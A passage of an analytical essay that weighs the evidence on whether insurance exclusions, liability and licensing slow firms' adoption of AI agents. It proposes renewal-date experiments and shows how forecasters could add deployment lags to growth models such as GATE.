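Company executives report more trouble with internal rules. In a survey by IBM and Oxford Economics, 75% of 1,667 senior executives said that governance, risk or compliance had delayed AI-driven action, according to EconoTimes' *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions* (2026). Those delays could have come from fear of lawsuits, security reviews or slow committees. IBM sells software for governing AI, so it benefits if executives see governance as a problem. But 48% of the executives said agents were already acting across their workflows, so delay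 had not prevented deployment at many of these companies.

In most of this evidence, a lack of skills is the top obstacle, and unclear law ranks second or third. A firm's lawyers may still have good reason to be cautious, but nobody has shown that insurance is one of the main obstacles. The main evidence for ranking it that high comes from surveys of insurance buyers and from companies that sell insurance for AI.

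### What firms did after the exclusions

Evidence of what firms do when they lose insurance cover would be more useful, but there appears to be no published study of this, and no well-documented case of a firm shutting down a working agent because an insurer refused to cover it.

National figures show no sign that firms retreated from AI after insurers gained the option of using the standard AI exclusions in January 2026. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) found that between 17% and 20% of firms used AI from December to early May, and the share then rose to nearly 25% by October. AI use also roughly matched firms' expectations. According to TechInformed, a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper found that in late 2025 just over 20% of firms expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21% did so in the second quarter of 2026. In 2023,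 by contrast, actual growth was only about half of what firms expected. An unexpected loss of insurance should have caused a similar shortfall in 2026.

But few customers may have had the exclusions in their policies by then. Joe Lam, who helped write the standard forms at Verisk, did not know in July how many insurers were adopting them, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). Alana McMullin, a lawyer interviewed for the same article, expects insurers to adopt exclusions quickly, but says they have reasons to hesitate, because broad exclusions could drive customers to competitors. Most business policies last a year, so a firm that renewed in December 2025 could keep its old wording for almost all of 2026.

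CSIS predicts a slowdown in its paper, but it also says that people in the market generally agree that today's insurance policies cover AI. If that is right, the slowdown should not have started yet, so rising use in 2026 does not count against the prediction.

Comparing licensed and unlicensed work is also inconclusive. According to Kent Applied's figures, AI use in health care and social assistance rose from 18.1% to 27.6% between November 2025 and October 2026, faster than among firms as a whole. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 50–60% of very large firms in finance and professional services, which includes law, use AI. The rate is similar in the information industry, where few jobs need a licence. Licensing hasn't kept AI out of these fields, but it may still keep agents under supervision. The Census Bureau's survey wouldn't show this, because a doctor who checks every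 draft and a hospital that lets an agent work alone would give the same answer.

Differences between European countries suggest that EU-wide rules are not the main constraint. In 2025, 42% of Danish firms used AI, compared with 9% in Greece, according to AI Council at BCCI. In Romania, the figure was 5%. All three countries are subject to the same AI Act and product liability directives, so those shared rules are unlikely to explain much of the gap. National rules on negligence and professional licences differ, but so do skills, wages and the mix of industries.

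### Why an effect might be hidden

Erin Kenneally, who has a commercial interest in the problem, told Hinton that firms often lose insurance cover "without notice". If she is right, those firms, unaware of the loss, will go on using their agents until an insurer refuses a claim. Lost insurance might therefore have no effect on adoption for a year or two, and then one well-publicised refusal could make many firms check their policies and restrict their agents within weeks.

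Large firms may also know about the exclusions and accept the risk. Agent use grew at billion-dollar companies but not at smaller ones, which could be because only large firms can afford an uninsured mistake, or because they have more engineers and more repetitive work to automate. Willison's chart of Census data gives the first explanation little support among the smallest firms. They can least afford a large loss, yet AI use was 23.3% among firms with one to four employees and 21.1% among those with five to nine. Owners of the smallest firms may feel they have little to lose, or may use AI only for tasks too minor to worry about.

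Other steps may also be slower than any legal one. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 software developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier and compared what the two produced afterwards.

| Work per developer | Increase with all AI tools |
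|---|---|
| Batches of saved code changes | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Software releases | 30% |

The extra output shrinks at each stage because people still have to review the code, combine it and decide what to release. Demirer and colleagues describe each stage with a formula in which AI's output and human effort are poor substitutes for each other. If the two count equally and human effort stays the same, output at one stage grows by a factor of

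*Y* = [½*g*<sup>−3</sup> + ½]<sup>−1/3</sup>

where *g* is the growth in what AI supplies to it. The exponent of −3 follows from their estimate of how easily one can replace the other. Twice as much code gives 21% more output, and an unlimited amount gives only 26% more.

Across four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose, but total use of them in their first three months did not. Either the extra apps were not very good or people had not found them yet.

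Permits cannot explain this shortfall in software. Liability could explain some of it, because a company that has to pay for a crash has good reason to require code review. But the study relies mainly on public projects, many of which are free and have terms that disclaim liability. Review seems to slow releases even where hardly anyone expects to be sued. The study does not cover software that companies build for internal use, and Demirer and colleagues warn that their estimates may not apply outside programming.

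A clinic might face the same problem with people's time. If its agent could handle three times as many renewals but staff had no time to follow up the difficult cases, cheaper insurance would help very little. Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026) describes a paper that cites financing as another constraint in the euro area. Banks find it hard to accept software and reorganised working methods as security for a loan, so firms may have to pay for AI from their own funds.

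### How to measure the effect of lost insurance

Comparing firms with different renewal dates can separate the effect of insurance from these other causes. If an insurer adds an AI exclusion to every policy that renews from 1 March 2027, firms that renew in March lose their AI cover at once, while firms that renewed in February keep it for another eleven months. A renewal date usually depends on when a firm first bought its policy, so the two groups should otherwise be similar.

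Researchers would count the firms in each group that let an agent act without approval, once in January and again in September. The results might look like these invented figures.

| Firms that let an agent act alone | January | September | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewed in February, still covered | 30% | 40% | +10 points |
| Renewed in March, cover removed | 30% | 34% | +4 points |

Agent use rose in both groups, but the exclusion reduced the increase by six percentage points. If half the March firms had negotiated the exclusion away, the reduction among those that lost cover would be about 12 points. Researchers would need about 1,000 firms in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a six-point difference, and a large insurer has many more customers than that.

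They should keep every firm in its original group, even if it changes insurer to escape the exclusion. Otherwise the March group would lose the firms that cared most about cover, and the effect would look too small. February firms that expect an exclusion the following year might also restrict their agents early, which would again make the effect look too small.

The data are hard to get because insurers know what each policy excludes, while the companies that supply agents know what those agents did. Demirer and colleagues solved a similar problem by combining public records from GitHub with Microsoft's own records of who used which AI tool. Records of purchases, refunds and deletions that an agent made without approval would be better evidence than an executive's answer to a survey.

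A second experiment could test whether firms fail to react to AI exclusions only because they don't know about them. An insurance broker could choose half of the affected firms at random and send them a plain letter explaining that their policy no longer covers AI, then send the rest the same letter a few months later. If only the first half restricted their agents in the meantime, that would mean firms had not reacted earlier because they didn't know about the exclusion. If neither group changed anything, the firms either did not need the cover or were willing to do without it.

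Utah's prescription trial could provide similar evidence on permits, because Doctronic's groups of medicines leave full review at different times. Researchers could compare the number, cost and waiting time of renewals in groups where the agent acts alone with those in groups where doctors still approve each one. If little changed when doctors stopped approving each renewal, the permit would not have been the main limit on the agent.

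The effect of liability is harder to test, because a new law or ruling usually applies to every firm in a state on the same day. If Ohio passed its bill to protect verified AI systems from some lawsuits, researchers could compare firms there with firms in neighbouring states, which would keep the old rules. But companies with offices in several states often set one policy for all of them, so the best comparison would be between small local firms on either side of the border.

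## Should AI forecasts include these frictions?

Until someone runs such comparisons, forecasters lack good data on how much delay to assume. Whether they need to assume any depends on what they are forecasting. Permission to deploy has little direct effect on when AI will be able to do a job, but a large effect on when firms can let AI do that job alone, and therefore on economic growth.

| Subject of the forecast | Example | Effect of permission |
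|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI judges prescription renewals as well as a doctor | Indirect, through developers' revenue and training data |
| Supervised use | A doctor signs renewals that AI has prepared | Small |
| Unsupervised use | An agent sends renewals straight to the pharmacy | Direct |
| Economic growth | Clinics treat more patients with the same staff | Depends on how much unsupervised use adds |

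### What experts expect

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel collects monthly forecasts from 339 people in industry, universities and policy. The median expert expects AI to assist with 18% of American work hours in 2030 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The panel's forecast for 2027 was 8%, according to *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, a Manifold prediction market on the same question.

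The question counts any hour in which generative AI helps, so it does not separate supervised from unsupervised work, and neither do most surveys of current use. The panel's forecast for 2030 could therefore be right even if no state relaxed any licensing rule.

The same panel also forecast capability in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, where the median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 AI would complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time. That already looks cautious, since METR measured time horizons of up to 27 hours in November 2026. An expert who underestimated capability could still be right about adoption, because adoption also depends on liability, insurance and permits.

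*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 but annual US economic growth of only 2.5%, compared with a typical medium-run forecast of 2.0%. This small increase is not a measure of legal friction, because although some respondents may have allowed for legal delays, others may think that better AI adds less to output than its developers hope.

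### What the models leave out

Epoch AI's *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, 2025) simulates how investment in AI leads to automation and how the extra output funds more investment. Erdil and Besiroglu helped build it, so it is not independent support for their view of explosive growth.

GATE ranks all work tasks from easy to hard. By default, AI can do 10% of them at the start. The share then rises with the logarithm of *effective compute*, which combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms, until AI can do everything. The simulated economy can use AI for a task as soon as AI is able to do it. Building chips and factories quickly costs extra in the model, but contracts, insurance and official approval cause no delay.

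With its default settings, the GATE model projects that the world economy will grow 23% in 2027. Potlogea and Ho (2025) call this "extremely unlikely" in *AI and explosive growth redux*, although both worked on the model. Epoch AI also warns users that GATE's results depend on the model's assumptions and are not Epoch's forecasts.

GATE has three optional frictions, all off by default. One makes developers invest less in research because others capture part of the benefit. Another makes investors unsure how much work AI will ever be able to do. The third prevents workers from moving to new tasks when AI takes over their old ones. With all three on, growth is still 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, and more than 30% near full automation.

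The *GATE* paper suggests that users imitate regulation by capping the largest training runs or taxing hardware. Both delay the date when AI can do a task, but neither represents permission to deploy. A rule that a doctor must sign each prescription, for example, restricts deployment without changing that date. The paper leaves limits on automating occupations such as lawyers and judges to later versions.

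The simulation's other settings are poor substitutes for these frictions. A user could make automation more gradual by increasing the gap between the compute needed for the first newly automated task and the last. But more computing power would then shorten the delay, whereas cheaper chips do not remove a licensing requirement. The uncertainty option lets investors believe that automation will stop at 30% of tasks, but in the simulation that belief is always wrong.

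A delay in deployment would affect GATE's growth figures and also weaken the reason to invest, because revenue would arrive later. GATE's ideal AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, 50 times the $500 billion that Potlogea and Ho give as an example of a large real commitment. Potlogea and Ho list expected barriers to adoption among the possible reasons for the gap. A review on Epoch AI's website also argues that taxes, subsidies and other distortions of investment could greatly affect timelines.

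On the other hand, GATE suggests that restrictions on licensed work alone might not prevent explosive growth. In its model, growth can exceed 20% a year once AI does 30% of tasks, and 30% a year once it does 50% to 70%. Employers need no permission to automate most American jobs, but many of those jobs are physical, and GATE does not model the robots needed to do them.

The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the group behind *AI 2027*, hardly deals with the wider economy. It forecasts when AI will take over coding inside an AI company, when it will match the best human researchers, and how fast it will improve after that. A licensing law would affect that timeline only indirectly.

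Legal friction can still affect what people conclude from the model. One of its authors started from a 43% chance that superintelligence would arrive within three years of fully automated coding, then raised it to 60%. A major reason was that the model leaves out the automation of hardware production and of the general economy, which could speed up AI progress. If liability and permits hold back that wider automation, part of the increase is unjustified. The correction may be small, because designing and making chips requires few of the permissions needed in medicine.

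Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too Fast to Adjust*, does include a parameter that regulation and liability rules could change. If *a* is the share of eventual automation that has already happened, it grows each year by

*κa*(1 − *a*)

which is slow at first, fastest in the middle and slow again at the end. Going from 10% to 90% takes about 4.4/*κ* years. If stricter liability cut *κ* from 1 to 0.5, that stretch would take almost nine years instead of just over four. A forecaster would still have to estimate how much a particular rule changes *κ*, and would need another parameter for a permanent ban, because *κ* affects only the speed.

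### How fast should adoption be?

Some economists have calculated how fast society should adopt AI, which is easy to mistake for a forecast of how fast it will. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models a technology that raises growth in every sector but might cause a disaster. If the disaster happens, some sectors that have adopted the technology cannot give it up. Nobody knows at first whether the disaster will happen, but each year without one makes it less likely. The safest sectors should therefore adopt first and the riskiest last.

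In their numerical example, there is initially a 20% chance that a disaster is coming. If one is, it arrives after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors using the technology then cannot switch back and suffer continuing damage worth one to five times their output. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is coming falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%.

Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the technology raises the growth rate from 2% to 2.6%, and almost 60 years if the rate rises to 3.8%. The more powerful technology should spread more slowly because its possible damage also grows faster. In the published version, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) limit this result to cases where the damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity.

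Firms would adopt AI agents too soon, because they pay for only part of the damage the agents cause. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a tax on each sector, equal to the expected damage its firms would not pay for, would correct this. Banning use in the most dangerous sectors until a set date would also help. Liability could work much like the tax, and permits much like the ban, so a delay that lowers a growth forecast might still leave people better off.

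But 40 to 60 years is a poor estimate of how long adoption will take. It depends on invented odds of disaster, and it assumes that governments do what the model recommends and that people learn about the danger by waiting. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, finds that if people learn by using AI, faster adoption is generally better, especially if they can reverse it. A clinic, for example, can only discover which renewals its agent gets wrong by letting it judge some.

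*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both kinds of learning. It recommends that regulators cap how far a technology can expand in each period and adjust the cap as evidence arrives. Utah's phased trial works a little like this. A forecaster could represent such a rule as a limit on growth rather than a fixed delay. If regulators let the use of agents double each year from 1% of cases, use would take six years to reach 64%, however good the agents were.

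### Why an average lag misleads

Suppose AI becomes able to do every task in the economy on the same day. Firms start using it for 60% of tasks after one year, for another 30% after three years and for the last 10% after eight. The average lag is

0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.1 × 8 = 2.3 years

but no task waits 2.3 years. Firms reach more than half of all tasks in year one and the last of them only in year eight. A forecaster who delayed everything by the average would miss the early wave and expect full automation almost six years too soon.

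The last tasks can matter a great deal, because goods and services usually need many tasks together. A hospital with unlimited AI diagnosis still needs someone to operate. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that automation multiplies output by

*f*<sup>(1−*ρ*)/*ρ*</sup>

where *f* is the share of tasks that AI does not do. The number *ρ* is negative and describes how well extra work on one task makes up for a shortage of another. When *ρ* is just below zero, it does so fairly well. When *ρ* is far below zero, output depends almost entirely on whatever is scarcest.

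With *ρ* = −1, the formula becomes 1/*f*². One factor of 1/*f* comes from people moving into the remaining tasks, which gives each task 1/*f* times as much labour. The other comes from the abundance of what AI produces. The table applies the formula to the lag example.

| Years since AI could do everything | Tasks left to people | Output if *ρ* = −0.65 | Output if *ρ* = −1 | Output if *ρ* = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
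| Less than 1 | 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 to 3 | 40% | 10 | 6.25 | 4 |
| 3 to 8 | 10% | 345 | 100 | 32 |

GATE sets the parameter for substitution between tasks to −0.65 by default. Erdil and Besiroglu give a plausible range from −1.2 to −0.14, but it comes from studies of how well machines replace labour in the American economy, which may be quite different from how well one task replaces another.

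These multiples are upper bounds, because the formula assumes unlimited AI labour on every automated task. Suppose instead that each automated task gets *N* times as much labour as it had before. With *ρ* = −1 and everyone working on the remaining tasks, output rises by a factor of

1 / [(1 − *f*)/*N* + *f*²]

| Tasks left to people | Unlimited AI labour | 100 times as much labour | Ten times as much labour |
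|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 6.25 | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| 10% | 100 | 53 | 10 |
| None | No limit | 100 | 10 |

If AI supplies ten times as much labour, a five-year delay in automating the last tenth of tasks doesn't reduce output, because the people who move into those tasks already provide ten times as much labour there. If AI supplies 100 times as much, the same delay cuts output almost in half. Permits that cover a small share of work therefore matter more to growth as AI labour becomes more abundant.

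AI labour may be scarce for some time. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the world's computing hardware could run at most about 100 million simulated workers, compared with a human labour force of about 3.6 billion. Hardware has improved since, but a shortage of chips could still limit output before permits do. The supply of buildings and machines would also limit output. In the GATE model, labour has a weight of 65% in production by default, so 100 times as much labour with the same buildings and machines would raise output only about 20-fold.

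Erdil and Besiroglu treat tasks that need human supervision as if AI could not do them at all, which is too pessimistic for much licensed work. In the earlier clinic example, a doctor who only checked an agent's work could handle 2.5 times as many renewals. If every remaining task gained as much from AI, the upper bound of 100 would rise to 250.

### Is a guessed delay better than none?

Potlogea and Ho worry that adding bottlenecks to GATE until its results look reasonable would force the result they wanted. A legal delay would make this especially easy, because someone who finds 23% growth absurd could lengthen the delay until growth fell to 3%, then present that as a finding. It would be more honest to choose the delay from evidence about deployment before seeing how it affects growth.

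That evidence is thin, because permits delayed long-distance drones much more than robotaxis, and neither is much like a software agent. But forecasters already accept weak evidence for other parameters. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* uses intuitive guesses for many of its parameters and publishes them so that readers can substitute their own.

Double counting is a more serious objection. The same post extrapolates the revenue of leading AI companies from about $20 billion, growing roughly fourfold a year, to $100 trillion by the end of 2031. Past revenue already reflects the time customers took to negotiate contracts and find insurance, so adding a further delay for the same customers would count that time twice. However, many of those customers buy AI for programming, so the trend is weak evidence of how long hospitals will wait. A forecaster can avoid most double counting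 by adding the delay only when converting a forecast of capability into a forecast of use.

Laws also change under pressure, so a forecast that assumes today's rules could overestimate the delay, or underestimate it if a fatal mistake or a wave of job losses led to stricter rules. This is a good reason to assign a probability to legal change, but not to leave the law out of the forecast.

A forecast that goes straight from what AI can do to what the economy produces assumes a lag of zero for every task. Utah's prescription trial has shown that assumption to be wrong for at least one task. A guess of two years, with a wide margin of error, is probably closer. A forecast of capability alone doesn't need to estimate the lag, as long as nobody treats its date as the date when the economy will change.

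### How to add the delay

Forecasts need different lags for different kinds of work. In the earlier split of American jobs, about 72% are open to AI without permission and up to 28% are restricted. Suppose that, once AI can do a task and the law permits it, firms automate half of the remaining tasks every two years. They cannot start on the restricted 28% until the law changes, and the chance of that is the same each year. The figures below are invented, except for the sizes of the two groups.

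| Yearly chance that the law changes | Restricted work automated after 5 years | After 10 years | All work automated after 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 49% | 65% | 83% |
| 30% | 46% | 85% | 72% | 93% |
| No change needed | 82% | 97% | 82% | 97% |

The chance of legal change matters much more to a forecast about medicine than to one about the whole economy. The figures for restricted work are averages of very different futures. If the law has a 10% chance of changing each year, there is a 59% chance that it will be the same after five years and that no agent will be doing restricted work alone. If the law changes in the first year, agents will be doing 75% of restricted work by the end of the five years. The change will be more gradual where 50 states decide separately.

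Averaging the share of tasks left to people before calculating output causes larger errors in forecasts of output. Suppose that this share is equally likely to be 10% or 40%. With *ρ* = −1 and unlimited AI labour, output rises 100-fold in the first case and 6.25-fold in the second, an average of about 53-fold. Using the average share of 25% gives only a 16-fold rise. Forecasters should calculate growth for each possible outcome, then average the results.

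For unrestricted work, the lag combines delays from training, reorganisation, contracts and insurance. To isolate the effect of insurance, a forecaster can rerun the forecast assuming that every firm can buy a policy immediately. If reorganisation is what limits the speed of deployment, the two forecasts will be identical. A large difference would mean that insurance is the limit.

The estimated chance of legal change should fall with each year that passes without one. Suppose a forecaster thinks the yearly chance is equally likely to be 10% or 30%. After five years without a change, the lower figure has a 78% chance of being right, and the forecaster's estimate for the next year falls from 20% to about 14%. A sudden improvement in agents could justify raising the estimate again, because legislators would have more to gain from changing the law.

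Several events could improve these estimates soon.

| Event | Estimate to revise |
|---|---|
| Doctronic's agent starts renewing prescriptions without a doctor's approval | Shorten the lag for licensed work |
| States license AI medical companies instead of granting one waiver at a time | Raise the chance of legal change |
| Firms whose 2027 policies exclude AI restrict their agents more than similar firms | Lengthen the lag for unrestricted work |
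| Drone deliveries grow quickly after a general federal rule | Shorten the lag between approval and wide use of machines |
| Courts make developers pay for agents' mistakes, and developers then forbid risky uses | Lengthen the lag for those uses |

A rise in overall AI use should not shorten the forecast lag for unsupervised agents by much, because most surveys count supervised use too.
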